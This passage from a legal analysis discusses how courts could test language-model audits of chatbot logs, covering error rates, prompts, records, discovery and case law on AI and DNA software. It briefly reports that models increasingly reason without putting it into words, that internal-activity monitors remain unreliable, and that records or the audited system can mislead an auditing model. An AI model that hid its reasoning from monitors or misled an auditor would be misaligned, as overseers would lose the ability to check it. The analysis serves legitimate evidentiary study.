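Models' written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a December note from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says that models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to working on tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. It already monitors models with some tools that read their internal activity, but doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made in 2025.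 *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

These tools are therefore a weak foundation for expert testimony. Most litigants also couldn't use them, because they require access to a model's internal activity, though a state that audited with a downloadable model would have that access.

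An ordinary experiment is more practical. If the model's stated reason for flagging a reply is that the dose was too high, the expert can lower the dose and run the model again. If the label stays the same, the stated reason wasn't decisive. The expert can then change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the name of the drug, and see whether the label changes. If the statistician relies on the model's explanations without such tests, the company can object under condition (c). A judge can't accept a method on the expert's word alone, and a model's explanation deserves no more credit. A plausible explanation also can't replace a measured error rate, although the draft note to Rule 707 would let a low measured error rate make up for a process that can't be explained.

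Text in the records, or conduct by the audited system, can also mislead the auditing model.

### Errors that do not average out

Across a million conversations, the random variation in independent mistakes roughly cancels out, but mistakes with a common cause do not.

In the dosing logs, a false alarm rate of 1% means about 9,950 false alarms. If the errors are independent, the actual number will rarely differ from this by more than 200, so an expert can subtract the false alarms from the total number of alarms with some confidence.

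Now suppose that the model's only mistake is to flag harmless conversations in which the chatbot repeats the dose printed on the packet. There are 19,900 of these, or 2% of the harmless conversations. The model flags all of them under half of the reasonable prompts and none under the other half. Averaged over the prompts, the false alarm rate is still 1%. But any one audit will have either 19,900 false alarms or none, so an expert who subtracts the average of 9,950 will be wrong by 9,950. Adding more conversations of the same kind would only increase the error.

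Testing the final prompt on a random sample of the disputed logs would reveal this problem, which an error rate from a different prompt or other records could hide. The expert should also sort the test's mistakes by cause, because 20 false alarms about packet doses call for a better prompt, while 20 unrelated ones may only call for a correction to the total. If the expert treats shared errors as independent and reports a narrow range, the company can object under condition (d) that the expert's opinion goes beyond what the method supports.

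Using several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. (A correlation of 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly.) If three models each mislabel 10% of conversations independently, a majority vote will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the vote will be wrong about 8% of the time, assuming the models either all make the same mistake or err independently.

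Models' errors may be less closely linked in labeling than in forecasting, which is a different task. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. An expert who testifies that three leading models agreed should therefore report how often they agreed on conversations that human readers say the models got wrong.

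### What an adversarial hearing would catch

At a hearing, the company will look for false alarms in the state's count and the state will look for missed breaches in the company's, because those are the errors that hurt them. This works well for mistakes visible in the text, but less well for those that take experiments to find.

| Failure | What the opponent needs to find it | Likely result at a hearing |
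|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | The log | Exposed |
| Guess on an incomplete record | The flagged conversations and time to read a sample | Usually exposed |
| Sensitivity to wording | The prompt and the same model | Exposed if the opponent can rerun the audit |
| Detail missed in a long record | The unflagged conversations and many hours of reading | Often missed |
| Same-family bias | Human labels and models from other developers | Exposed only if the opponent pays for the comparison |
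| Selective prompting | A record of every run | Missed if the record is incomplete |
| Misleading explanation | The ability to alter conversations and rerun the model | Often missed, because the explanation sounds convincing |
| Error shared by several models | Human labels for a random sample | Missed if both sides rely on similar models |

The last row is the most worrying. If the state and the company use different models that misread packet doses in the same way, their counts will agree, and neither side will have reason to question what looks like corroboration. A judge who suspects a shared error could appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 to label a random sample. That would be safer than relying on the judge's own research, which the Federal Circuit criticized in *Barry*.

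## Checking how the method was applied and getting the records

The company needs the state's prompt, labels and model version to rerun the dosing audit with different wording, just as the state needed the company's logs to run it. These records matter under Rule 702(b) and (d), which require the judge to decide whether the data were sufficient and whether the expert applied the method reliably in this case. Even an excellent validation study won't show that the method was applied reliably if nobody can show that the audit used the same prompt as the study.

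### Records that an audit should leave behind

| Record | Condition | What an opponent can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| The logs, with a digital fingerprint and daily totals | (b) | Whether anyone removed or changed conversations |
| The selection rule, as a written query or program | (b) | Which conversations the finding can describe |
| Every prompt tried, with dates and results | (d) | Whether the state kept the prompt with the most convenient count |
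| The model's exact name and version, and the date of each run | (d) | Whether the state audited with the model it had tested |
| The settings, including any limit on length | (d) | Whether the model read whole conversations |
| The raw output for each conversation, including errors and refusals | (d) | Whether the software recorded the answers correctly |
| Human corrections, with the original labels and reasons | (d) | Whether the corrections mostly favored one side |
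| The final tally and the program that produced it | (d) | Whether the labels add up to the reported count |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character in the file changes the string, so matching hashes show that nobody has altered the logs since the first calculation, but they don't rule out earlier changes. The statistician could check for missing conversations by comparing each day's total with the company's own usage figures.

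The raw outputs matter because a separate program turns them into a count. Suppose the model refused to assess 2,000 conversations about overdoses, and the program recorded each refusal as "no breach". The count would then miss any breaches in those conversations, which are among the most likely to contain them.

### Why a second run can give different labels

A language model calculates a probability for each word that could come next, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "breach" has a probability of 60%, about four runs in ten will produce the other label. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most probable word, but some services don't let customers change the setting.

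Two runs can differ even at temperature zero. Commercial servers process many customers' requests in groups, and the size of a group can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can affect the last digits. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). This rarely matters unless the model rates two possible next words almost equally, so it mainly affects borderline conversations.

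Changes to the model are a bigger problem. A developer may update a model without renaming it, or withdraw it. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week, while a lawsuit can last for years. Using a dated version, if the developer offers one, prevents most silent updates, but the developer can still withdraw that version.

The statistician can measure the instability by repeating part of the audit. In this invented example, the statistician randomly draws 400 flagged and 2,000 unflagged conversations and runs the same prompt on each one ten more times over several days.

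| Original label | Conversations | Flagged in all 10 reruns | Flagged in 7 | Flagged in 2 | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 340 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1,993 |

The flagged conversations were flagged again in 3,720 of 4,000 reruns, or 93%. The unflagged ones were flagged in 19 of 20,000 reruns, or about 0.1%. At these rates, a complete rerun would lose about 1,010 of the original 14,450 flags (7%) and add about 940 new ones, so the total would hardly change. The estimate of new flags is rough because it depends on only seven conversations.

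The statistician should report both rates, because overall agreement between two complete runs would be about 99.8% and, like overall accuracy, would hide the problem when flags are rare. The test would cost about 2.4% as much as the audit for 24,000 reruns, but it measures consistency, not accuracy.

Stored outputs solve much of the problem. The attorney general is offering the labels from one run, and people can check those labels against the conversations even if the model no longer exists. But stored outputs can't show how the labels would have changed under a different prompt. A newer model can't show this either, because it may react differently to the same change.

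A model with downloadable weights (its parameters) is safer in this respect because both sides can keep a copy that the developer can't update or withdraw. Reruns with the same software, hardware and settings should match closely, and often exactly. But the weights can't be used to recover a lost prompt or missing logs.

### Obtaining the other side's records

In federal court, the company gets some of this material without asking. Under Civil Rule 26(a)(2)(B), an expert hired to testify must provide a written report containing every opinion, the reasons for it, and the "facts or data considered by the witness". "Considered" is broader than "relied on", so a statistician who looked at counts from 12 prompts probably has to disclose all 12.

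That rule doesn't help if the attorney general offers the labels through a certificate or a lay investigator, because no expert has to write a report. Under the draft note to Rule 707, judges would ask whether the opponent received equivalent information. Without an expert report, the company would have to rely on document requests under Civil Rule 34, which can cover the prompts, raw outputs and programs if they are relevant and the burden is proportionate. Under Civil Rule 45, it can also subpoena a model developer that isn't a party to the case.

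Work-product protection may limit what the company gets. Civil Rule 26(b)(3) protects material that a party prepares for litigation, especially if it reveals a lawyer's thinking. Rule 26(b)(4) protects drafts of the expert's report and most messages between the expert and the lawyers. It does not protect facts or data that the lawyers supplied and the expert considered, or assumptions that the lawyers supplied and the expert relied on. A lawyer who wrote the dosing prompt might claim that it reveals legal strategy. That claim is weak for the final prompt, since nobody can assess the method without it, but stronger for discarded prompts that the statistician never saw.

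A state could have a consultant try 12 prompts and give the statistician only the last one. Rule 26(b)(4)(D) generally shields the work of consultants who won't testify, so the company should ask the statistician under oath who chose the prompt and what else that person tried. The state has to prove that it applied the method reliably, so a judge could reasonably hold an evasive answer against the state.

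Trade secrets and users' privacy usually justify limiting access rather than refusing it. Under Civil Rule 26(c), a judge can issue a protective order that restricts who sees the material and what they may do with it.

### The order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a New York federal court. They want to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduces their articles. They originally asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI later resisted producing the whole sample and offered to search it for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing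 to do with the claims about ChatGPT's outputs.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Wang thought three safeguards protected users' privacy well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) adds that conversations without the plaintiffs' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense.

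The order is a useful precedent for anyone who needs to test a count. If the chatbot company gave the state only the conversations its own software flagged, the state could look for false alarms but not missed breaches. The order's fair use reasoning is specific to copyright, however, so the attorney general should explain the statistical need for apparently harmless conversations and not just cite the order.

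Even a sample of 20 million chats can be unrepresentative. The law firm Anderson Kill points out that this one excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and business customers' chats. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million selected chats because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They say this left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up their articles online.

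The reason conversations were deleted matters as much as how many were deleted. Suppose 50,000 conversations are missing from the dosing logs. If they contain breaches at the same rate as the rest, the count omits only 250 breaches. If users were more likely to delete conversations about overdoses, and the missing ones have ten times the breach rate, it omits 2,500.

Removing personal details can also damage the evidence. OpenAI first produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, made with an AI tool. Wang said this was over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. In a dosing audit, a tool that removed patients' ages could make it impossible to tell whether a dose was permitted. The parties should test redaction on a small sample before applying it to all the records.

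The plaintiffs later learned that OpenAI had another 78 million conversations with identifying details already removed. OpenAI argued that these came from the same pool of conversations as the 20 million. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them and another 10 million. All 88 million dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Their rate of copying may therefore differ from that of later logs.

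In an order quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI lawsuits, Wang also found that OpenAI's designated witness was "not sufficiently or properly prepared" to testify. An attorney general should therefore question the company about its existing datasets and search tools before agreeing to a small sample.

### *State v. Pickett* and access to source code

*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court, concerned a fatal shooting in which some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for traditional analysis. A private company, Cybergenetics, analyzed them with its TrueAllele program and linked Pickett to a gun and a ski mask. The defense asked for the program's source code, the instructions written by its programmers, before cross-examining the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin.

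Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret, that the defense already had more than 30 validation studies and publications, and that the defense could test the program online. He estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years. Cybergenetics offered an inspection, but it would be supervised and recorded on video, only handwritten notes would be allowed, and breaking the terms would bring an automatic $1 million fine.

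The appeals court held that Pickett was entitled to the code under a suitable protective order, and to records of its design, testing, bugs and changes. A defendant must first show a particular need for the material. Judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how they can protect the company's secrets, and any other relevant facts of the case.

There were good reasons not to rely on the validation studies alone. Perlin and current or former employees had taken part in them, and Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, told the court that the version used in the case was newer than all of them. Upturn also said that when an expert examined the code of FST, a DNA program in New York, it had errors and didn't implement the methods used in FST's own validation studies.

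*Pickett* is only persuasive authority outside New Jersey. The court also relied partly on a criminal defendant's right to due process, so a company facing civil penalties would have a weaker claim to disclosure. The court's answer to the trade-secret objection should still apply, since civil courts have long used protective orders to protect trade secrets.

### Reading the code or running the model

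An expert can usually learn more from access to run a language model than from access to its code. A DNA program's code contains the rules it follows, so an expert who reads it carefully may find a wrong rule. A language model's code mostly performs arithmetic on the model's parameters, so an expert could read all of it and still not know whether the model treats the dose printed on a packet as a breach. Running the model on 200 conversations about packet doses would show this within a day.

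Experts sometimes neglect this option even for DNA software. In a New Jersey case over another program, STRmix, the State complained that most of the defense experts had "never even bothered to try" it. This is the prosecution's account, and running a program may not expose a rare coding error. But an expert who has refused a fair chance to test a tool is less convincing when speculating about how it might fail.

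The access must be fair, however. The opponent needs the same model version, prompt and settings, enough capacity for thousands of runs, and permission to report the results. In the draft note to Rule 707, Furman's committee gives "meaningfully available research licenses" as an example of access.

If the auditing model belongs to the chatbot company, the state may have to work on the company's computers. The news organizations inspected OpenAI's training data this way. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and later said that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. An order for such access should therefore let the state's experts save their work and keep it confidential from the company.

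The opponent should still ask for the code that sends conversations to the model and counts its answers. This code is usually short, and the state's own staff may have written it for the case, so trade secrets are a poor reason to withhold it. It could also contain an error like FST's. If the validation study used whole conversations but the audit code cut them off after 50 messages, the study would have tested a different method from the one the state used.

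### When the records are gone

If the attorney general's team has lost its prompts, as happened to the expert in *Matter of Weber*, the judge can find that the state hasn't proved the method was applied reliably and exclude the count. Civil Rule 37(c)(1) also generally prevents a party from using information it should have disclosed, unless the failure was justified or harmless. A milder remedy would be to let the statistician repeat the audit with proper records, if there is time. The judge could also limit the evidence to conversations that human readers have confirmed as breaches, because the reliability of those findings doesn't depend on the lost prompts.

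If an outside developer has retired the model, it may be neither party's fault that the model is unavailable. A count can still be reliable if the state kept the labels and people checked a suitable sample. The judge should be more skeptical of a claim that other reasonable prompts would have given similar results, unless the state tested this while the model was available.

Civil Rule 37(e) applies when a party had a duty to preserve electronic records for litigation, lost them because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. For example, if a chatbot company deleted the logs behind a reassuring count, the judge could stop it from relying on that count. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the logs were unfavorable, or decide the case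 against the company, only if there is a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the logs. Routine deletion before anyone could foresee a lawsuit doesn't break the rule.

Asking early for a preservation order can prevent such a loss. Wang issued one in May 2025 covering ChatGPT outputs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, and Stein refused to overturn it that June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). These orders harm users' privacy because the company must keep conversations they wanted to erase.

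The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs despite the order. In their July 2026 motion, they ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use of their articles, and to instruct the jury accordingly. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The motion still appears to be pending.

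A finding like the one the plaintiffs want would settle a disputed fact without measuring a rate. In the dosing case, a judge could similarly tell the jury to presume that deleted logs contained breaches, but an attorney general trying to prove about 5,000 breaches would still have to estimate the number from the surviving logs.

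## How courts have ruled on software and AI tools so far

No US court appears to have decided whether a language model's reading of AI logs is reliable enough for trial, so the judge in the dosing case would have to reason from rulings about other tools. Judges have tended to exclude expert opinions that relied on AI tools the experts couldn't explain. They have admitted results from DNA software, which came with years of published testing, much more readily. They have mostly not applied *Daubert* to the programs lawyers use to search documents.

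### Experts who couldn't explain their tools

In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a patent case in Delaware, NuVasive's damages expert used two commercial tools to help value eight patents. One of them, Derwent, gave each patent a "Combined Patent Impact" score, but the expert admitted he didn't know how Derwent calculated it. Judge Richard Andrews concluded that this made the score "impossible to test", according to *Experts Must Understand Their Sources of Supporting Information*, an account of the ruling by the law firm Panitch Schwarze. Derwent's machine learning also seemed to have linked one of the patents to the wrong company.

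The expert did understand the second tool, IPLytics, but he gave equal weight to each of its inputs without a reason. One input was the number of inventors named on a patent, which Andrews thought a "dubious" sign of value. Andrews excluded the testimony.

Panitch Schwarze goes too far in concluding that damages experts should not rely on AI output at all. The patent "impact" score couldn't be checked without its formula, because nobody can look up a patent's true impact. But a person can check a label on a dosing conversation by reading the conversation. If the company cites *Jackson* because the statistician can't explain the auditing model, the statistician's best answer is the model's error rate on conversations whose correct labels are known.

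The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Matter of Weber* (2024), from the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York. Judge Jonathan Schopf considered a family dispute over whether a trustee should have sold a house in the Bahamas years earlier and invested the money. The beneficiary's expert had estimated the lost returns and cross-checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot. He couldn't remember his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked.

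Schopf asked Copilot himself what $250,000 in a particular index fund would have grown to. On three court computers, it gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. He acknowledged that the differences were small (about 0.3%), but thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. This test is strict but not very informative, because three identical answers could all have been wrong. Comparing the answers with the fund's published returns would have tested their accuracy.

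He also asked Copilot whether it was reliable, and it replied, "You bet." When he asked whether its calculations were good enough for court, it replied that experts should verify them. A language model generates such replies in the same way as any other text, so they are poor evidence of its accuracy.

The outcome didn't depend on the chatbot, because Schopf had already found that the trustee breached no duty and had rejected the expert's figures for other reasons. For example, they started more than three years before the trust owned the house. But he also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that courts should hold a hearing on it under *Frye*, the general acceptance test that New York uses instead of *Daubert*. He contrasted the expert's unsupported assurance that his field accepts AI tools with *People v. Wakefield* (2022), where New York's highest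 court allowed DNA software after experts had explained its mathematics and pointed to peer-reviewed articles.

Eric Goldman's blog post *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* argues against a special rule for AI. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to disclose the spreadsheet, so an expert who uses a chatbot should disclose the prompts. The attorney general has good reason to accept this reading of *Weber*, because it requires only the prompts and outputs that a careful audit already keeps.

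An expert who has used a chatbot can still be allowed to testify. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes a New York federal case about how to secure an axe's head to its handle. The court admitted an engineer's testimony because he had based his opinion on decades of experience and consulted ChatGPT only after finishing his report. A statistician who counts breaches with a language model can't make this argument, because the model produces the count.

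Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* also finds a mixed record. It cites *In re Celsius Network* as an example of courts excluding evidence when experts fail to verify AI output or explain their method, and *United States v. Sterlingov* as an example of courts admitting evidence after the proponent lays an adequate foundation.

### Invented citations

Many of the rulings on experts and AI are about false references, which have little to do with whether a tool can classify or count. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) treats the two problems separately. Whether a report's citations are real doesn't show whether its analysis is sound or whether its author understands it.

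In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), the Minnesota court accepted that the defendant's witness was qualified to testify about AI and deepfakes, but excluded his testimony because he had carelessly cited sources that AI had made up. The judge wrote that this "shatter[ed] his credibility" (Riper and Shah, 2025, *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony*). The mistake in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025) was smaller. In a dispute over how many of Claude's chat records to sample, a data scientist at Anthropic cited a real statistics article, but Anthropic's lawyers had formatted the citation with Claude, which gave the wrong title and authors. The judge struck the paragraph that relied on the citation.

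Neither ruling is evidence about how well a language model labels conversations. But a court could exclude an attorney general's count, even if it was well tested, because the statistician used a chatbot to write the footnotes.

The distinction doesn't hold when the opinion depends on the invented sources. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a defense brief about a causation expert, Dr. Sawyer, who cited ten sources that don't exist. According to the brief, he copied wording from them into his report, based his conclusions on them, and at first falsely claimed to have read them. If so, the report lacked sufficient facts or data under Rule 702(b), whether a person or an AI tool wrote the citations.

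### DNA software: how appeals courts read testing and error rates

In *United States v. Gissantaner*, police found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. Skin cells on the gun came from three people. STRmix, a program that separates mixed DNA, matched Gissantaner to the smallest contributor, who had left eight or nine cells, or 7% of the DNA. It calculated that the mixture was 49 million times more likely if he had contributed to it than if he had not.

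In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the trial judge, Janet Neff, heard experts from both sides and appointed two more. She excluded the STRmix evidence, mainly because she thought the Michigan police laboratory hadn't shown that the software worked on samples as small as the one in this case. The Sixth Circuit reversed her ruling in 2021, in an opinion by Judge Jeffrey Sutton.

Under *Daubert*, courts consider whether a technique "can be (and has been) tested". Sutton called the meaning of the words in parentheses unclear and treated the main question as whether scientists could test STRmix. They could, by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether the program identified them. He generally left arguments about whether the testing was good enough to cross-examination. On this reading, almost any language model passes the testing factor, because anyone can give it conversations with known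 answers. The attorney general would still have to show a reliable method under Rule 702(c), but couldn't lose on this factor merely because the tests were weak.

Sutton based the error rate on a study that compared DNA mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to them. STRmix correctly excluded them 99.1% of the time. Most of its false matches had low scores, far below 49 million, which is a good reason to trust a high score more than a low one.

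But the laboratory's data for very small samples didn't include false positive rates, which was one of Neff's concerns. Sutton answered that this laboratory and others had tested such samples, and that the rule doesn't require "unstinting perfection in presenting test results". He also pointed out that Neff knew the sample was small only because STRmix had measured it. The defense could raise any missing figures at trial. A judge who followed this approach might admit the dosing count with only an overall error rate, even if most of the errors were in long conversations.

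The auditing model in the dosing case has a 1% false positive rate, almost the same as STRmix's. That rate is low when a laboratory compares one suspect with one gun, but it produces 9,950 false alarms across the harmless dosing conversations. The attorney general should not be able to cite *Gissantaner* to argue that 1% is always good enough.

In *United States v. Anderson* (2026), the Third Circuit agreed with nearly all of Sutton's reasoning, in an opinion by Judge Bove. TrueAllele, the program in *Pickett*, had linked Hunter Anderson to a gun with a ratio of 11.5 trillion. The government's expert, who founded the company that makes TrueAllele, cited a false positive rate of 0.005% from a study he had helped conduct. He put the rate for human analysts at 2% to 6%.

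He estimated the chance of error for a match as strong as Anderson's at about one in 146 trillion. No experiment could confirm this directly, because by the rule of three it would take about 438 trillion tests without a false match. The figure is an extrapolation, and its accuracy depends on the same kind of statistical modeling that the defense was questioning.

Bove also wrote that the court focuses on false positives when it considers error rates. That focus makes sense when the prosecution offers a match, and it would suit the attorney general's count. It would be wrong if the chatbot company offered an audit that found no breaches, because missed breaches would then matter most.

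The defense argued that programs average six errors per thousand lines of code. Bove dismissed this as speculation because nobody had tied the average to TrueAllele. He refused access to the source code, partly because the defense could test the program without it. Opponents of an audit can expect the same response if they quote a general hallucination rate, so they need to find errors in the dosing labels.

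The Ninth Circuit was less receptive in *United States v. Russell* (2024), finding that a trial judge had been wrong to admit STRmix results without a *Daubert* hearing and that the mistake was not harmless. It relied partly on a draft report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which noted a lack of public data for independent assessment. Bove thought *Russell* unpersuasive because the final report dropped another criticism that the court had relied on. The final report kept the point about public data, but he replied that outside review has never decided the question under *Daubert*. According to Midpage's summary of *United States v. Carney*, the court there ruled more as *Anderson* did, finding that gaps in a DNA laboratory's validation and error rates affected only the weight of the evidence.

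### The 2016 report on forensic science

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology examined methods that forensic experts use to match evidence to a source, such as comparing fingerprints, bite marks or marks on bullets. Courts had admitted such methods for decades, often without a good estimate of how often examiners were wrong. The council wanted studies in which examiners judge samples with known answers. It argued that an examiner's experience or a profession's confidence in its own method can't replace that evidence. It found only one properly designed study of matching bullets to guns.

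The council was more positive about DNA software, but it thought the published evidence supported the programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest had contributed at least 20% of the DNA. Gissantaner's supposed share was 7%. Sutton's opinion doesn't name the council's report, but it cites newer evidence that had filled part of the gap in the five years since, including tests by the FBI and an article that combined results from 31 laboratories.

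The council's limits on DNA software are also a model for how the attorney general should describe a validated method, by stating the kind of conversation, the maximum length and the languages for which it is reliable.

### Machine learning in document review

Lawyers have used machine learning for more than a decade to decide which documents to hand over in a lawsuit. A program sorts millions of emails into relevant and irrelevant. The main measure of success is recall (also called sensitivity), which is the share of the relevant documents that the program found.

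The parties estimate recall by sampling. Suppose a program selects 60,000 of a million documents, and lawyers find that 54,000 of these are relevant. They then read 1,500 of the 940,000 rejected documents at random and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%, which suggests that the program missed about 9,400. Recall is therefore 54,000 / (54,000 + 9,400), or about 85%. Sampling error in the rejected set alone gives a range of about 78% to 91%.

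This works because relevant documents are fairly common, whereas missed breaches in the dosing logs are very rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026) treats recall in such "low-richness" collections as a separate problem and covers stratified sampling (sampling different groups of documents separately).

Courts mostly don't apply *Daubert* to software used for document review. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an early decision approving machine learning for this purpose, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck wrote that Rule 702 doesn't govern how parties search for documents. Courts usually consider whether the search was reasonable and proportionate to the case. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the court in a recent case, *Schulte*, took the same approach to Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool. The court didn't require more validation than it would for older software,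 and it let the party narrow the documents with search terms before using the tool.

Running search terms before an AI tool can make recall look better than it is. If the terms keep 70% of the relevant documents and the tool finds 85% of those, the whole process has found only about 60%. Measuring recall for the whole process requires sampling the documents that the search terms removed.

The lenient standard is sensible for document review because the jury sees the emails rather than the program's labels, and can judge the emails without knowing how the lawyers found them. The attorney general could rely on these cases if the auditing model only located conversations for people to read. The cases give much weaker support for presenting the number of labels as evidence, because the jury would then be relying on the accuracy of the program's labels.

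### How well judges screen

In his memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra writes that courts "seem to be using Daubert quite well" when an expert relies on AI, and that the case law shows no difficulty in adapting it. He cites *Jackson* and *Weber* as examples.

Critics of forensic evidence, however, argue that courts often accept a method because it is widely used or because the expert presenting it has good credentials, without asking how often the method is wrong. The rulings give both sides some support.

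| Ruling | What the expert used the tool for | Error rate the judge relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jackson* | Scoring patents | None | Excluded |
| *Weber* | Checking an investment calculation | None | Rejected |
| New York axe case | Confirming a finished opinion | None | Admitted |
| *Gissantaner* | Matching DNA to a gun | About 1% false matches | Admitted on appeal |
| *Anderson* | Matching DNA to a gun | 0.005% false matches in one study | Admitted |

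*Jackson* and *Weber* are weak evidence for Capra's view because they were easy cases. Neither expert could explain a tool he had relied on, and *Weber* applied *Frye*, not *Daubert*. A harder case would involve an expert with a popular model, several published studies and a validation set that doesn't resemble the disputed logs. Judges have had few chances to show whether they would notice the mismatch.

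Reported rulings are also a biased sample. They mostly cover challenged evidence, so they can't show how much unreliable AI output reached a jury without objection. Capra's observation that the case law shows no difficulty has the same weakness as an audit of only flagged conversations.

The DNA rulings support the critics in one important respect, because relying on earlier rulings can become circular. To show general acceptance, the Sutton court cited nine earlier decisions admitting STRmix, and the Bove court noted that courts had admitted TrueAllele in 37 cases. Each court that admits a program gives the next court another reason to admit it. The Bove court was also untroubled that the government's expert had helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele, because anonymous scientists had reviewed them. Peer reviewers can spot a badly designed study, but they don't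 usually repeat the study to check its results.

Both appeals courts discussed false positive rates in detail, and the programs they considered had been tested far more than most auditing prompts will be. Courts more often fail by accepting a rate without asking whether it applies to the claim than by ignoring measurement. The National Academies' manual should help a little, because it tells judges to ask whether a model was designed for the use at hand.

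Some lawyers think *Daubert* itself is too weak for AI. At a January hearing, Christina Cambo, a Florida defense lawyer, said that even developers can't give an error rate for a language model's output, according to the committee's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026). But a party can measure the error rate for one prompt on one set of records, so her point is a better argument for requiring that measurement than for abandoning *Daubert*.

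At the hearing, Mark Abramowitz, a plaintiffs' lawyer, described a use of AI that closely resembles an audit of incident reports. Drug companies collect complaints about their products, and some have said they want AI to help handle them. If a model records chest pain as heartburn, the company's files will understate what it had reason to know. Abramowitz said lawyers can now question the employee who decided how to record a complaint.

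### Rulings on language models that read records

Only a few disputes involve an expert who used a language model to sort or judge a large body of text, and the courts have mostly not ruled on reliability.

Mayer Brown (2026) describes a dispute that ended in an order to disclose an expert's AI prompts and outputs. The Conservation Law Foundation hired Dr. Oreskes as an expert on the history of climate science. She and a research assistant used a generative AI tool to find potentially relevant documents among those the defendants had produced. She disclosed this in her report, with some search terms and frequencies. The defendants also wanted the prompts and outputs, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Farrish granted their motion to compel. The ruling should help the chatbot company obtain the dosing prompts, though it doesn't establish whether the tool missed important documents.

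A dispute in South Carolina over PCB pollution in a lake raises questions about both drafting and method. Mealey's (2026) reports that the parties disagree about whether an industrial hygienist's AI tool produced fake citations that his opinion depends on, or whether he used it only to summarize documents and can account for every source. Even if all the citations are real, the other side could still ask whether the summaries omitted anything important.

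The case closest to an AI-derived audit finding is *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, in which authors are suing the AI companies Databricks and Mosaic for copyright infringement in a California federal court. The plaintiffs' expert used ChatGPT to assess whether another AI model had memorized their works and styles. The defendants argue that prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its answers doesn't make someone an expert, according to Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026). The plaintiffs reply that he easily passes what Mealey's *Authors* (2026) calls "the low bar for admissibility". That phrase may not help them, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Engilis* that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favor of admission.

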